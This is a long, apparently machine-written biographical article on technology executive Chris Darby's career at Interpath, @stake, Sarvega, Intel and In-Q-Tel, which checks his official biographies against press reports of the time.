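# Chris Darby's career: from @stake and Intel to In-Q-Tel and the US commission on artificial intelligence

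## Telecommunications, Interpath and @stake, to 2003

Christopher A. R. Darby is a technology executive who ran In-Q-Tel from 2006 to 2023. In-Q-Tel is an independent non-profit that invests in companies whose technology the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and other US intelligence agencies need. Before that, he ran three small technology companies in turn and spent a year as a vice president at Intel. From 2019 to 2021 he also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress set up to advise on AI and US national security.

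The table below lists Darby's posts with their dates. Most of it comes from the career summary that In-Q-Tel (2006) issued when it announced his appointment. The last entry comes from the Milken Institute's biographical page, *Christopher Darby*. In-Q-Tel gave no dates for Interpath or @stake, so those dates come from press reports of the time.

| Dates | Organisation | Darby's post |
|---|---|---|
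| Before Interpath | Bell-Northern Research and Northern Telecom (telephone equipment) | Network architecture, then manager of European data consulting |
| Before Interpath | Digital Equipment Corporation (computers) | Executive for telecom initiatives, strategy and alliances |
| To spring 2000 | Interpath Communications (rented business software) | President and chief executive |
| 2000 to 2003 | @stake (security consultancy) | President and chief executive, later chairman and chief executive |
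| July 2003 to August 2005 | Sarvega (network devices for XML, a text format for business data) | President and chief executive |
| August 2005 to September 2006 | Intel | Vice president and general manager, Middleware Products Division |
| September 2006 to 2023 | In-Q-Tel | President and chief executive |
| 2019 to 2021 | NSCAI | Commissioner |
| From 2023 | Cerberus (investment firm) | Global Head of Venture Investments |

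### Early career and Interpath

Darby earned an economics degree at the University of Western Ontario and started work at Northern Telecom, the Canadian equipment maker later called Nortel, and its research arm, Bell-Northern Research. According to The Wall Street Transcript's *Christopher Darby* (2000), an interview with a short biography, he worked there on data switching and on ISDN, a standard for sending voice and data digitally over ordinary telephone lines. He then managed the company's data consulting business in Europe. At Digital Equipment Corporation he worked on strategy and alliances. The biography credits him with "a major role" in a partnership between Digital, Microsoft and the telephone company MCI, but is vague about what he did.

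Judging by his biographies, Darby first became a chief executive at Interpath Communications in North Carolina. According to WRAL TechWire, the company dated back to 1993 and was one of the first internet firms in the Research Triangle area. Capitol Broadcasting Company, a local broadcaster, sold it in 1998 to the electric utility Carolina Power & Light, which later became Progress Energy. Capitol said Interpath had 70 employees and more than 9,000 customers when it announced that the firm would combine with CaroNet, the utility's fibre-optic network business.

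Interpath became an application service provider (ASP), a company that runs business software on its own computers and rents access to it over a network, an early form of cloud software. A manufacturer that wanted SAP's programs for accounts and stock could pay an ASP to use them instead of buying licences and servers and hiring people to maintain them. Interpath offered software from SAP, Microsoft, Netscape and others, and it was unusual in owning the fibre that carried the traffic.

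In *A Leaner, Faster Interpath* (Bushaus, 2002), Joel Schleicher, a later chief executive, said that under the utility Interpath had been an internet provider, a local telephone company, a reseller of long-distance calls, an ASP and a consultancy. At its height it employed about 700 people. Bushaus wrote that, by most accounts, it had grown too quickly. WRAL TechWire put the utility's spending on it at more than $150 million.

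In May 2000 the investment firm Bain Capital and the utility each agreed to put $50 million into Interpath. Bain took 65 percent of the company, and the utility kept the fibre. Bushaus wrote that Bain "replaced" Darby with Schleicher, but InternetNews' *Interpath Undergoes Ownership Change*, published the day after the companies announced the deal, quotes the chief financial officer, Michael Fox, as interim president. Most likely, Darby left before the announcement or with it, Fox filled in, and Schleicher took over once Bain had control. The reason Darby left is less clear. Bushaus was introducing an interview with Darby's successor twenty months later, and "replaced" could mean either that Bain pushed Darby out or that it filled a vacant post.

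According to In-Q-Tel's summary of his career, USinternetworking, a rival ASP, later acquired Interpath. That description is generous, since Bain held the majority of both companies by 2002 and merged them after USinternetworking had gone through bankruptcy with debts of more than $262 million. Interpath was down to 200 employees at the start of that year, and about 110 of those who remained at the merger had to choose between severance pay and a move to Maryland. Darby had left two years before the merger. The overexpansion before May 2000 happened at least partly while he was in charge, but the utility owned the company and paid for the growth, and the reports do not apportion blame between them.

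### How @stake began, and who assembled it

@stake was a consultancy that sold advice and testing to protect computer systems. The venture capital firm Battery Ventures began developing it in-house in about the spring of 1999, by Darby's later reckoning. It launched publicly on 6 January 2000, when @Stake (2000) announced more than $10 million in funding from Battery and a merger with the L0pht, a well-known group of Boston hackers. The L0pht's members looked for flaws in commercial software and published them, and also sold a password-cracking program. They had once told Congress that they could take down the internet within minutes.

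*'Nothing's Going to Last Forever'* (Fisher, 2018) collects the L0pht members' memories of how they came to sell. They first negotiated with another consultancy, Cambridge Technology Partners, and offered to test its defences so that it would know what it was buying. They got into the voicemail of the vice president leading the talks, learned the most the firm would pay, and turned down the lower offers. When they presented their findings, the executives worked out what had happened and never spoke to them again. @stake was the next buyer. Chris Wysopal, known as Weld Pond, recalled that the L0pht and Dan Geer had each agreed, through intermediaries, to join if the other did. Geer, a security engineer who had managed systems development at MIT's Project Athena, became chief technology officer.

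Darby cannot have assembled the first and most famous of @stake's security researchers, although his official biography, as In-Q-Tel gave it in 2006, says he "assembled a group of the world's leading security researchers" there. The launch release lists Geer as chief technology officer, Mudge of the L0pht (Peiter Zatko) as head of research and John Rando, formerly of Compaq, as chairman. It lists no chief executive, and according to Bushaus, Darby was still running Interpath then. A month later, Computerworld's *Hackers Are Your Friends* (2000) named Mudge and the analyst Ted Julian as the founders and credited Julian with bringing in the managers.

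Darby was chief executive by 13 November 2000, when The Wall Street Transcript interviewed him, and may have arrived some months earlier. A L0pht member called Space Rogue told Fisher that the investors decided the company needed "real management" and brought in a chief executive, who fired him. Poulsen (2000), in *@Stake jilts Phiber Optik*, dated Space Rogue's departure to June 2000, so @stake probably had a new chief executive within weeks of Bain's arrival at Interpath. However, Space Rogue did not name the person, and the dates alone do not establish that it was Darby.

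Darby has a better claim to the growth that followed. In February 2000 @stake had about two dozen hackers on its staff. In 2001 Darby said the L0pht's members made up less than 3 percent of all employees. Poulsen had listed seven of them still at the company the previous September, and if all seven were still there, @stake had more than 230 employees. Some of the newcomers were presumably researchers, so in a looser sense Darby did assemble a group. In-Q-Tel's other statement, that he built a business spanning North America and Europe, is accurate as written.

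### What the company sold

Darby gave the fullest account of the business in *Christopher A.R. Darby, Net security strategist*, a Route Fifty interview from the 2001 RSA security conference. @stake served banks and telephone companies, mostly very large ones. Europe brought in 40 percent of its business and North America 60 percent. An engagement began with planning and strategy, then moved on to designing the client's systems. While the client built them, @stake acted mainly as project manager. Afterwards it might audit an application and show the client how to harden it against attack.

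Darby presented @stake's lack of products as a selling point, saying "We sell only our knowledge". A consultant who also sells firewalls has a reason to recommend them. At the launch, Mudge had told Computerworld that @stake had no such hidden agenda. *Symantec to Buy Security Firm @stake* (Bekker, 2004) reported that by September 2004 the company also sold products for security auditing and analysis, though consulting was still its main trade. Darby also kept @stake out of managed security, which meant running clients' defences for them, because it took too much capital. In eWeek's *Whats @stake For Security Services* (2001), he said he did not mind being smaller and "highly valued".

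The L0pht brought @stake publicity, but it also led clients to ask who would be inside their networks. Darby called the group a strong addition but "not statistically significant". He said that @stake checked the background of everyone it hired and did not hire criminals, and he pointed to staff who had come from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the White House. In August 2000 the company tried to recruit Mark Abene, once famous as Phiber Optik, but dropped him after a background check because he had spent ten months in prison after a hacking conviction in 1993. Space Rogue, by then an outsider, told Poulsen that the industry used to say it didn't hire hackers and now said it didn't hire criminals, since every firm employed hackers whether it knew it or not.

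### Darby's views on security

Darby talked about security as a problem of risk and money. He told eWeek that a company will "never be 100 percent unhackable" and should work out what it stands to lose before deciding how much to spend. He compared this to a bank, which has to understand a risk before it can place a sensible bet. He thought companies relied too much on network defences such as intrusion detection, and said firewalls were not "much more than speed bumps". He wanted more attention given to applications and to what information a company stores, where it keeps it, and who would want it.

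Some of this suited @stake's business. The firm sold no firewalls, so it had no sales to lose by criticizing them, and "there is no silver bullet" was a useful message for a consultancy that billed by the project. But the same reasoning led Darby to talk clients out of spending. He said @stake often told customers that parts of their networks were not worth securing because nobody cared about the data there. He also accepted that too much protection can drive customers away by making a company hard to deal with.

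When an interviewer asked Darby whether the line between corporate and national security was blurring, he said he did not think there was a line any more. The country depends on its power grid, telephone networks and financial systems, and private companies operate much of this infrastructure. The government also depends on these systems, so it cannot be secure unless they are.

Darby wanted the government to respond with tax incentives. He argued that security takes capital spending, and that officials confuse security with policy, which is quicker and cheaper to produce. He thought regulation was a poor tool because a rule becomes dated "almost as soon as it's printed", while attackers and technologies keep changing. He also thought regulation gives companies no reason to design security in over the long term.

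There is a sound economic case for this, although he did not spell it out in the interview. If a breach at a telephone company hurts people who are neither its owners nor its customers, the company will spend less on protection than would be best for the country, and a subsidy can make up the difference. The case against regulation is weaker. His complaint applies to rules that prescribe particular technologies, but much less to rules that hold a company responsible for the damage, which would also give it a reason to spend more. He also left it somewhat unclear how much help companies needed, since he said that over time they would have to invest in security or "they won't survive".

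In June 2003 Darby returned to the subject for business readers in *The myth of secure computing*, a *Harvard Business Review* article he wrote with Robert D. Austin (Austin and Darby, 2003). The title fits what he had told eWeek two years before.

Government was not one of @stake's target markets, and Darby described its public work as "virtually pro bono": lectures at the Army War College, seats on advisory panels, and research shared because of its bearing on national security. He said that, as a Canadian living in the United States, he felt an obligation to contribute. In-Q-Tel stated in 2006 that he had advised on the formation of the Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that he had testified before Congress on the security of critical infrastructure. The Wall Street Transcript's *Christopher Darby* (2005) also mentions the testimony, but describes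 him as advising the department on "post 9/11 cyber threat models", not on its formation. The claim that he testified is plausible for someone in his position, but it rests on these two biographies, which are not independent of each other and name no committee or date.

### Microsoft, the Geer dismissal and the sale

Microsoft was a client of @stake, and the relationship became a public matter twice in 2003, first through a study. Taft (2003), in *Net, WebSphere Security Tested*, reported in June that Microsoft had commissioned @stake to compare the security of its .NET Framework with that of IBM's WebSphere, a rival platform for building business applications on the web. @stake spent more than 1,500 hours on the work and ran over 100 test cases. According to the summary in Microsoft's blog post *@Stake Security Study*, the testers scored each feature on how far the platform allowed good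 practice, how good the documentation was, and how much code, skill and time the developer needed. .NET came out ahead, although @stake wrote that the "differences were not large" and praised IBM's access controls, among other things.

A spokeswoman, Lona Therrien, said that Microsoft had no input into how @stake ran the tests. That may well be true, but commissioned comparisons still have the problem that the sponsor chooses the question. The Microsoft blogger wrote approvingly that the company's own guidance for developers had made "a direct and substantial difference in the outcome".

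Darby left soon afterwards. On 21 July 2003, siliconindia's *Sarvega names new President and CEO* (2003) reported his move to Sarvega and described him as @stake's former chairman and chief executive.

Two months later, on 24 September, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance was itself a danger. Nearly all computers ran the same operating system and so had the same flaws. A worm that could enter one could spread to the rest, including any spare machines that shared the weakness. They wanted governments to use regulation to increase the diversity of operating systems, whereas Darby preferred tax breaks. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body whose members included Microsoft's competitors Sun and Oracle, published the report. The list of authors included Geer's post at @stake.

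On Thursday 25 September @stake announced that Geer no longer worked there. Its officials told Fisher (2003), in *@stake Axes CTO Over Security Claims*, that they had not known of the paper before it came out, that Geer's last day had been that Tuesday, and that Microsoft had not pressured the company. Wysopal, now director of research and development, said the company accepted the value of diversity but disagreed with how the paper framed it. An unnamed official was blunter, telling Computerworld in *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* (2003) that a corporate officer should have known Microsoft was a client, and that the issue was "ethics and respect for clients", not the content.

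In *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal* (Fisher, 2003), Geer said his dismissal had surprised him because he had said much the same things in speeches and papers throughout his time at @stake and thought it was his job to be ahead of others. On the Wednesday he had introduced himself to reporters as an @stake employee but added that the opinions were his own. He could not reconcile the company's dates. He said it would be "forever impossible to ascertain" whether Microsoft was involved, though a powerful customer may not need to ask. Bruce Schneier, a co-author who also sat on @stake's advisory board, thought there had been pressure, though perhaps not overt. Microsoft denied any involvement.

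Geer was right that @stake cannot have dismissed him over the paper on Tuesday if it learned of the paper on Wednesday. Computerworld's sources gave the obvious explanation, that the company fired him after publication and backdated the decision to distance itself from the report. There is less evidence that Microsoft was involved. Nobody produced a request from Microsoft, and the reason the unnamed official gave doesn't require one, since @stake could have acted on its own to keep a large customer.

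There is no evidence that Darby was involved in the decision. He had taken the job at Sarvega two months before, and press reports of Geer's dismissal do not mention him. Siliconindia's wording suggests that he did not stay on as @stake's chairman after he stopped running the company day to day, though he may have done so for a time. Geer later took a post at In-Q-Tel while Darby was running it.

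Symantec, the security software company, announced on 16 September 2004 that it was buying @stake. It did not disclose the price, but the closest comparison is the $86 million that its rival McAfee had paid a month earlier for Foundstone, one of @stake's main competitors. By @stake's own count, its customers still included six of the world's ten largest financial institutions, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Symantec to Purchase Digital Security Corporation @stake* (2004). But its staff had shrunk to 115, according to Fisher's *Symantec Buys Security Consulting Pioneer @stake* (2004), about half the number that Darby's remark in 2001 implies. Wysopal was almost the only member of the L0pht left. Many who had gone blamed a more formal atmosphere and their unease at working for big software vendors such as Microsoft.

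As chief executive, James Mobley led @stake through its sale to Symantec, fourteen months after Darby moved to Sarvega. Darby's biographies mention the sale after his title at @stake, so readers could easily assume that he led it.

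## Sarvega, Intel and the appointment to In-Q-Tel, 2003 to 2006

After @stake, Darby joined Sarvega, a company near Chicago that made XML appliances. These are dedicated network devices that read, check, secure and route XML messages.

### Why companies bought XML appliances

An XML message labels each piece of data with a tag. A purchase order might have one tag for the buyer, one for each item and one for the total. Two companies with different software can exchange the order as long as they agree on the tags, and they can add new ones later.

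That flexibility makes XML slow for a computer to read. The message arrives as a long string of text, which the computer has to parse by working through the characters to find where each piece of data begins and ends. eWeek's *Appliances Accelerate XML Data Traffic* reported in 2002 that this takes more computing power than handling binary data. Ted Schadler, an analyst at Forrester Research, called it "a huge amount of overhead" when he spoke to Sundaram for *Sarvega Delivers Xtreme XML* (2003). Companies had first tried to cope by adding servers.

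XML was also easy to abuse. It carried the traffic of web services, programs that call on one another over the internet, and came in through the same channel as ordinary web pages. Firewalls typically let it through with little or no inspection, as Fisher explained in *Sarvega Appliance Inspects XML Traffic* (2004). An attacker could hide a database command inside an order, or send a piece of data too long for the memory set aside for it. *Guide to Secure Web Services* (Singhal, Winograd and Scarfone, 2007), written for the US standards institute NIST, traced the problem to the design of web services, whose easy access to data and automatic connections between programs make them attractive but conflict with traditional security controls.

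Sarvega's answer was to take this work away from the servers and give it to a box in front of them. The box was the XPE 2000, which weighed 60 pounds and cost about $60,000. Computerworld's *Sarvega releases XML switch management tool* gives the example of a company that wants every purchase order above $1 million to go to a particular server. Suppose an order for $1.2 million comes in:

1. The appliance receives the order before any server does, and parses the text to find the tags.
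2. It compares the order with a schema, the agreed description of which tags an order must have and what each may contain. An order with no total, or with letters where the total should be, fails here.
3. It checks who sent the order and whether that sender may place one, and looks for signs of an attack.
4. It applies the routing rule. The rule points to the tag for the total and asks whether the number there exceeds 1,000,000. It does, so the appliance picks the special server. An order for $40,000 would go to the usual one.
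5. If the chosen server expects a different layout, the appliance rewrites the order to suit, then sends it on.

According to ITPro Today's *SOAP/XML Firewalls*, some products filtered out malformed messages before checking the sender's identity, and others did so afterwards. An ordinary internet router could not have applied the $1 million rule, because it forwards data by address and does not read the order inside.

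Sarvega's management software let a company change the threshold on all its boxes with one command. Before that, according to co-founder John Chirapurath, someone had to walk up to each box and configure it separately.

CommWorks, a subsidiary of the network equipment maker 3Com, used an XPE 2000 for customer trouble reports. According to IT World Canada's *XML routers may boost communication*, CommWorks' support staff had been handling hundreds of outgoing e-mails and phone messages a day, and the new system sent the reports automatically. Sarvega's founders told Sundaram that clients were saving millions, but gave no supporting figures.

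### Darby at Sarvega

Chirapurath, Sunil Gaitonde and Girish Juneja met at an entrepreneurs' event in Chicago in 1999 and founded Sarvega. Gaitonde, who had sold an earlier company to Cisco, ran Sarvega until Darby arrived in July 2003. siliconindia reported that Darby also joined the board and that Gaitonde would be chief technology officer.

According to the same report, Sarvega had closed a $10 million funding round, which brought its total funding to more than $20 million. Sarvega (2003) had announced the round on 11 June, when Gaitonde was still chief executive, so Darby did not raise the money. Steve Bowsher of InterWest Partners, a new investor, and David Cowan of Bessemer Venture Partners, an existing one, joined the board. Most of the money was for sales and marketing, so the investors probably wanted someone who had run a larger business to spend it, though neither announcement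 gives a reason for the change of chief executive.

Darby took over a company that already had a working product, customers and cash. Over the next two years Sarvega expanded from a single device to a range and focused more on security. In March 2004 it launched the $55,000 Guardian Gateway, which inspected XML traffic for attacks, and a simpler $45,000 model. Darby told Fisher that people working with XML did not understand that security was "about risk mitigation and not locking everything down". He said that complying with a standard for proving users' identities did not help if an attack had taken the system down.

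He had made the same argument at @stake, but he was now selling a security product, and he had once presented selling none as a virtue. In March 2005 he told The Wall Street Transcript that XML firewalls were one of Sarvega's three product lines. This conflicts less with his old complaint about firewalls than it might seem, since he had wanted more attention given to applications, and an XML firewall examines the data that applications receive.

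Darby expected the work of handling XML to move from individual computers to routers and switches, as the handling of internet traffic had in the 1980s. In June 2004 Sarvega launched a router meant to do this work. Juneja told Seeley, for *XML routers turbocharge Web services* (2004), that many products simply forwarded a message to a fixed destination. Sarvega's router also supported "publish-subscribe" delivery, in which systems register for certain kinds of message and the network sends each message to every system registered for its kind.

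Sarvega also looked for government work, which @stake had not treated as a target market. In November 2004 it announced a joint laboratory in Washington with the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, a think tank, to study threats to XML systems (Sarvega, 2004). Darby was a senior fellow at the center by the following March, though it is unclear whether the fellowship or the partnership came first. In December Wisconsin's Department of Justice chose the Guardian Gateway for a system to share criminal and vehicle records between local, state and federal agencies. Two months later Darby hired Peggy Weigle, who had run a web security company and led its sale, as chief operating officer.

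Sarvega was still small, with revenue of $7 million in 2003, according to *Intel buys XML router company* (2005). That is equivalent to selling fewer than 120 boxes at $60,000 each.

### The sale to Intel and a year in middleware

On 17 August 2005 Intel (2005) announced that it had bought Sarvega, on undisclosed terms. Richard Wirt, who ran Intel's software group, said that customers were demanding better XML performance and that the purchase would add value to Intel's computing platforms. Darby called Sarvega's technology "an ideal complement" to Intel's hardware. Intel promised to keep selling and supporting Sarvega's existing products. Intel's investment arm, Intel Capital, was already one of Sarvega's backers, according to Converge Digest's *Intel Acquires Sarvega for XML Appliances* (2005).

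Intel supported its case with a forecast by the research firm ZapThink that XML would grow from 15 percent of internet and corporate network traffic in 2004 to almost 50 percent in 2008. In 2003 the same firm had estimated that XML made up less than 2 percent of traffic on company networks. The two figures cover slightly different traffic, but such a large jump in about a year suggests that nobody had a reliable count.

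Sarvega's founders had told Sundaram in 2003 that "the start-and-sell era is over", but they sold the company to Intel two years later. Tech Monitor found Intel "cagey" about its plans beyond a general strategy of bundling chips with software, as it had done for wireless laptops. It doubted that Intel had paid a great deal, because the market for XML processing had grown more slowly than the start-ups had hoped. If so, Sarvega's investors may not have made much on their $20 million.

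Darby became vice president and general manager of Intel's Middleware Products Division. Middleware is software that sits between operating systems and applications and lets different programs exchange data. Very little is on record about what he did in the job. A biography reproduced in LittleSis' *Chris Darby had a position (VP of Middleware Products) at Intel Corporation* describes him as responsible for Intel's open-source and commercial infrastructure software, but gives no budget, staff numbers or results.

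Intel executive Pat Gelsinger said in a speech on 7 March 2006 that the company had made two purchases to speed up XML (Intel, 2006). Sarvega supplied the software, and Conformative supplied a chip that Intel planned to build into its future platforms.

Intel released Sarvega's technology in December 2007 as software libraries that programmers could build into their own applications. In Intel's tests, the libraries processed XML at least twice as fast as free alternatives, according to *Intel Launches XML Suite Aimed at Enterprise SOA* (2007), but Intel did not test them against specialist chips, their strongest competition. The product also put Intel in competition with appliance makers, some of which were its customers. Work on the product may have begun under Darby, but he had left Intel more than a year before its release.

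### In-Q-Tel loses two chief executives

Gilman Louie, who had sold a computer games company to Hasbro, was In-Q-Tel's chief executive from its creation in 1999 until the end of 2005, when he left to start a venture capital firm. Amit Yoran replaced him in early January 2006. Yoran had founded a security company, Riptech, sold it to Symantec for $145 million, and then spent a year in charge of cybersecurity at the Department of Homeland Security.

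Yoran resigned in April, after less than four months. *Four Months Later, In-Q-Tel Again Needs New CEO* (O'Hara, 2006) reported that he said his reasons were entirely personal, as he had three young children and the job kept him on the road. He called it "a very amicable parting" and agreed to stay on as a part-time consultant. Louie told the investment trade publication Buyouts that everyone had said Yoran was doing great but that it was "a grueling job" (*In-Q-Tel CEO quits after 4 months*).

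Yoran had hired an old friend, Mark Frantz, in March to lead the investment team. In-Q-Tel later offered Frantz the post of interim chief executive, but he left in July and Scott Yancey took the post instead.

When Darby's appointment ended the search, Buyouts gave a different explanation for the turnover. It reported that conflicts between In-Q-Tel's managers, its trustees and the agencies that funded it had contributed to all three departures. An unnamed source "familiar with the situation" said that nobody there could agree on "what In-Q-Tel is supposed to be". No one repeated this on the record, and Buyouts dated Yoran's departure to May, a month after he left.

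A dispute over In-Q-Tel's purpose is plausible. According to O'Hara, its budget had grown from between $30 million and $35 million to more than $50 million within several years, and it had gone from serving the CIA almost alone to serving several agencies, though it still dealt with all of them through one CIA office. People could easily have disagreed over whose needs came first. But there is little evidence that such a dispute drove Yoran out, and he could have been tired of both the travel and the arguments.

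### The appointment

In-Q-Tel hired the recruitment firm Heidrick & Struggles to run a national search, and Darby said a recruiter had approached him. In-Q-Tel announced his appointment on 29 August 2006, and he was to start on 18 September. He was 47, had been born in Ottawa and was by then a US citizen.

In an interview with Hilzenrath for *Cyber Security Specialist Named to Lead In-Q-Tel* (2006), Darby said "I'm an operator at heart" and that companies had hired him "to nurture and build" them. He gave few details of his plans but said his mandate was to grow In-Q-Tel and listen to its customers.

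Lee Ault, the chairman of the board, told Hilzenrath that the most pressing needs included nanotechnology and longer-lasting batteries. In In-Q-Tel's announcement, he said the top priority was delivering solutions to the CIA and the other agencies. Stephanie O'Sullivan, who headed science and technology at the CIA, said the agencies had "high expectations of continued technology returns" from In-Q-Tel's investments, but did not mention financial returns. Yancey pointed to Darby's experience of working with venture capitalists, but Darby had gained it by managing companies they funded. His biographies list no earlier job as an investor.

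Darby also told Hilzenrath that he already had the necessary security clearances but had not spent much time in Washington. His limited time there is somewhat surprising, given In-Q-Tel's statement that he had advised on the formation of the Department of Homeland Security. He could have advised without visiting often, and his clearances suggest some earlier government work, but he was probably not a central figure in setting up the department.

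### "Led and sold three technology companies"

Hilzenrath, citing Ault, reported that Darby had "led and sold three technology companies". Darby had led three, but the dates support only one sale. The date of Interpath's merger comes from Musich (2002), *USi Emerges From Chapter 11*.

| Company | When Darby stopped running it | When it was sold |
|---|---|---|
| Interpath | By May 2000 | May 2002, in a merger with USinternetworking |
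| @stake | By July 2003 | September 2004, to Symantec |
| Sarvega | August 2005, with the sale | August 2005, to Intel |

In Bain Capital's May 2000 deal for a majority of Interpath, the utility that owned Interpath gave up control. Darby may have helped to prepare that deal, which could lend the claim some support, but his biographies cite the later deal with USinternetworking.

The mistake may have been Hilzenrath's rather than Ault's, since the words "led and sold" fall outside the quotation marks and could be a paraphrase. In-Q-Tel's announcement mentioned the sales of @stake and Interpath without crediting Darby with either.

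## Running In-Q-Tel, 2006 to 2023

Darby ran In-Q-Tel for almost 17 years, longer than his four previous posts put together. An ordinary venture capital firm buys stakes in young companies hoping to sell them at a profit, whereas In-Q-Tel puts any gains into new projects. Steve Bowsher, who worked under Darby and later succeeded him, said its goal is "pilots and adoptions" (quoted in German, 2025, *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril*). A pilot is an agency's trial of a start-up's product, and an adoption means the agency keeps using it.

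### From an agency's need to a product in use

In-Q-Tel's work starts with a problem that an agency wants solved. The In-Q-Tel Interface Center, an office inside the CIA, collects these problems, passes them to In-Q-Tel and manages its contract with the CIA. In-Q-Tel's technical staff then use what they call architectures, detailed maps of a field such as energy or computing. An architecture lays out the technologies that a particular use depends on, so that staff and agency can see what is missing and which start-ups might supply it. *Inside The IQT Playbook*, a guide by Anderson, an In-Q-Tel executive, describes these maps as its main tool for dealing with government. In 2015 the staff drew one up for commercial space, when many in government doubted that private companies had much to offer there. It pointed to radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, and In-Q-Tel invested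 in Capella Space, which was building them.

In-Q-Tel looks at about 1,000 companies a year. Bowsher trained junior staff to find promising ones in magazines and newsletters and cold-call them, because he didn't want to choose only among those that applied. The vetting can be severe. In 2004 one chief executive told a researcher at the Air Force Institute of Technology about "a bunch of PhDs sitting in my office for two or three months". In-Q-Tel also briefs the agencies on companies it turns down. A CIA science director told Bowsher that he valued these briefings because new technology no longer took him by surprise.

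IQT's (the name In-Q-Tel now uses) *Our history* gives the current terms for companies that pass. Under a technology development agreement, In-Q-Tel invests between $500,000 and $3 million, largely to adapt the product to what the agencies need. It can instead buy shares for $250,000 to $500,000 to follow a technology that the agencies may want later. Either way, it gets a small stake and an observer's seat on the company's board. An older page, IQT's *Who We Are*, adds that the stake was usually a warrant, a right to buy shares later at a set price.

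The CIA sees almost every In-Q-Tel investment decision, according to The Wall Street Journal's *CIA's Venture-Capital Firm, Like Its Sponsor, Operates in Shadows* (2016). In-Q-Tel never publicly discloses how much it invests, and by 2016 it had left more than 100 of its about 325 investments unannounced. Some details appear in its tax filings. *The CIA's venture capital firm has been busy lately* (Dugan, 2021) reported that In-Q-Tel had paid $1.6 million for development work to Wickr, an encrypted messaging company that did not appear on In-Q-Tel's website.

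In-Q-Tel usually invests alongside private firms. In 2016 it said they invested $15 for each dollar of its own, and more recently about $40. We can't tell from these figures how much of the private money would have come anyway, since In-Q-Tel looks for companies with a commercial market, but its backing probably attracts some of it. Paul Kwan of General Catalyst, a venture firm that has invested in several companies after In-Q-Tel did, told German that the vetting was worth going through for the "stamp of approval".

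The agency then has to test the product and find the money to buy it. In February 2020 Darby told a House subcommittee that In-Q-Tel was "not a government procurement vehicle". According to the hearing transcript, *Emerging Technologies and National Security* (House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, 2020), he said that In-Q-Tel had about 500 portfolio companies, that 78 percent had successfully piloted their technology, and that the intelligence community had adopted 57 percent of "those companies". That is about 285 companies if he meant the whole portfolio, or about 222 if he meant only those with successful pilots. Either would be a good record for such young companies, but he did not define adoption, which could mean anything from one team using a product for a year to a whole agency depending on it.

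### Where it goes wrong

In a 2001 review that Congress had required, the group Business Executives for National Security concluded that the CIA gave In-Q-Tel too little direction and was slow to adopt the technology In-Q-Tel found.

Timing is another problem. Start-ups typically raise enough money for 12 to 18 months, but government budgeting is slow and can't begin until the customer has some idea of the price. A company can therefore complete a good pilot and still run out of money before the order arrives. Anderson advises both sides to discuss price at the outset, and also warns against adapting a product so heavily that only the government wants it. The company then has to maintain two versions and will tend to neglect the government's.

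Sometimes the product fails. Altaeros, an In-Q-Tel company, made a blimp that carried a communications antenna and flew without a ground crew. In-Q-Tel staff and officials from an agency that German could not name watched a demonstration at an old mining site, where the blimp ripped apart in the air. The agency suggested buying stronger fabric from a military supplier, and the next version worked.

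### A camera in a ball

Bounce Imaging is one of the better documented investments from Darby's years. The company started in 2012 with the idea of a softball-sized rubber ball covered in cameras. A police officer throws it into a room, and software stitches the pictures into a single view in all directions and sends it to a phone. Early on, the company had about ten employees and $1 million a year in business, and around 100 police forces were trying its cameras.

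In-Q-Tel took the idea to its government partners and concluded that they could use the camera if Bounce made a few changes. Bounce already planned to make them, but not soon. In 2018 In-Q-Tel invested an undisclosed amount and paid to have the work done sooner. The police got the same improvements, which avoided the problem of two versions, and according to Anderson commercial sales rose. Bounce then began working with the Defense Department. By 2025 Bounce's chief executive, Francisco Aguilar, said the company had tripled its staff, expected $15 million in business that year and would soon have almost 1,000 systems in the department. He said that US Special Operations Command used the camera regularly.

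In this case In-Q-Tel seems to have found the product first and then looked for who needed it, so the process does not always begin with an agency's request. The evidence comes from the two parties with the most reason to praise the deal. Bounce might have reached the military without help, but it had been growing slowly, and Aguilar did not think it would have won a defence contract without In-Q-Tel.

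In-Q-Tel's investments in data analysis are harder to trace. In 2015 it backed a company that analysed cryptocurrency transactions, after Anderson's team won over sceptics inside In-Q-Tel. Anderson writes that the company later won business across the public sector, but does not name the company or any agency that used it.

### How Darby described the job

In 2016 Darby gave The Wall Street Journal two examples of In-Q-Tel's achievements. One company analysed chemical compounds in carpets, and its work led to a way of detecting deadly chemicals in Iraq and Afghanistan. Another company's work on satellite antennas led to portable ones for troops and intelligence agents in remote places. He said customers had told him that In-Q-Tel's technology had "saved countless lives".

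By 2020 he was talking more about what private investors would not fund. In *The Unseen Conflict*, his written testimony to the House subcommittee, Darby (2020) called American venture capital "a pattern recognition business". Investors look for companies that resemble past successes, which often means software with a steady subscription income. They avoid university projects, which are at too early a stage, and chip makers, which need a lot of money before they earn any. Darby argued that the government should invest where private investors would not, or where its money would attract theirs.

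The argument fits In-Q-Tel's experience with small companies like Bounce, whose market would never have interested a large fund. It offers much less support for relying on In-Q-Tel itself in semiconductors, where $3 million buys little. Darby seems to have accepted this, because he asked Congress for legislation on chips and said he was speaking only for himself.

### Growth, and how much of it was Darby's doing

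ProPublica's *In Q Tel Inc* collects figures from the organisation's tax filings, beginning with the year to March 2011.

| Year to March | Revenue | Contributions, included in revenue | Total assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $57.8 million | $56.5 million | $178 million |
| 2014 | $130.6 million | $84.3 million | $339 million |
| 2017 | $139.9 million | $127.6 million | $535 million |
| 2020 | $133.4 million | $103.2 million | $625 million |
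| 2021 | $324.4 million | $115.9 million | $928 million |
| 2023 | $184.1 million | $124.3 million | $1,028 million |

The contributions are probably almost all government money, since they are close to the $100 million or so a year that German reports In-Q-Tel receives from taxpayers. In-Q-Tel's budget was already more than $50 million when Darby arrived, so this funding hardly grew in his first four years and then more than doubled in the next six. New investments also sped up. In-Q-Tel had backed more than 90 companies by August 2006 and 200 by May 2013, according to *Venture capitalism for spy games* (Coster, 2013), and it reached 500 investments in 2020. That is roughly 16 a year from 2006 to 2013 and more than 40 a year from 2013 to 2020.

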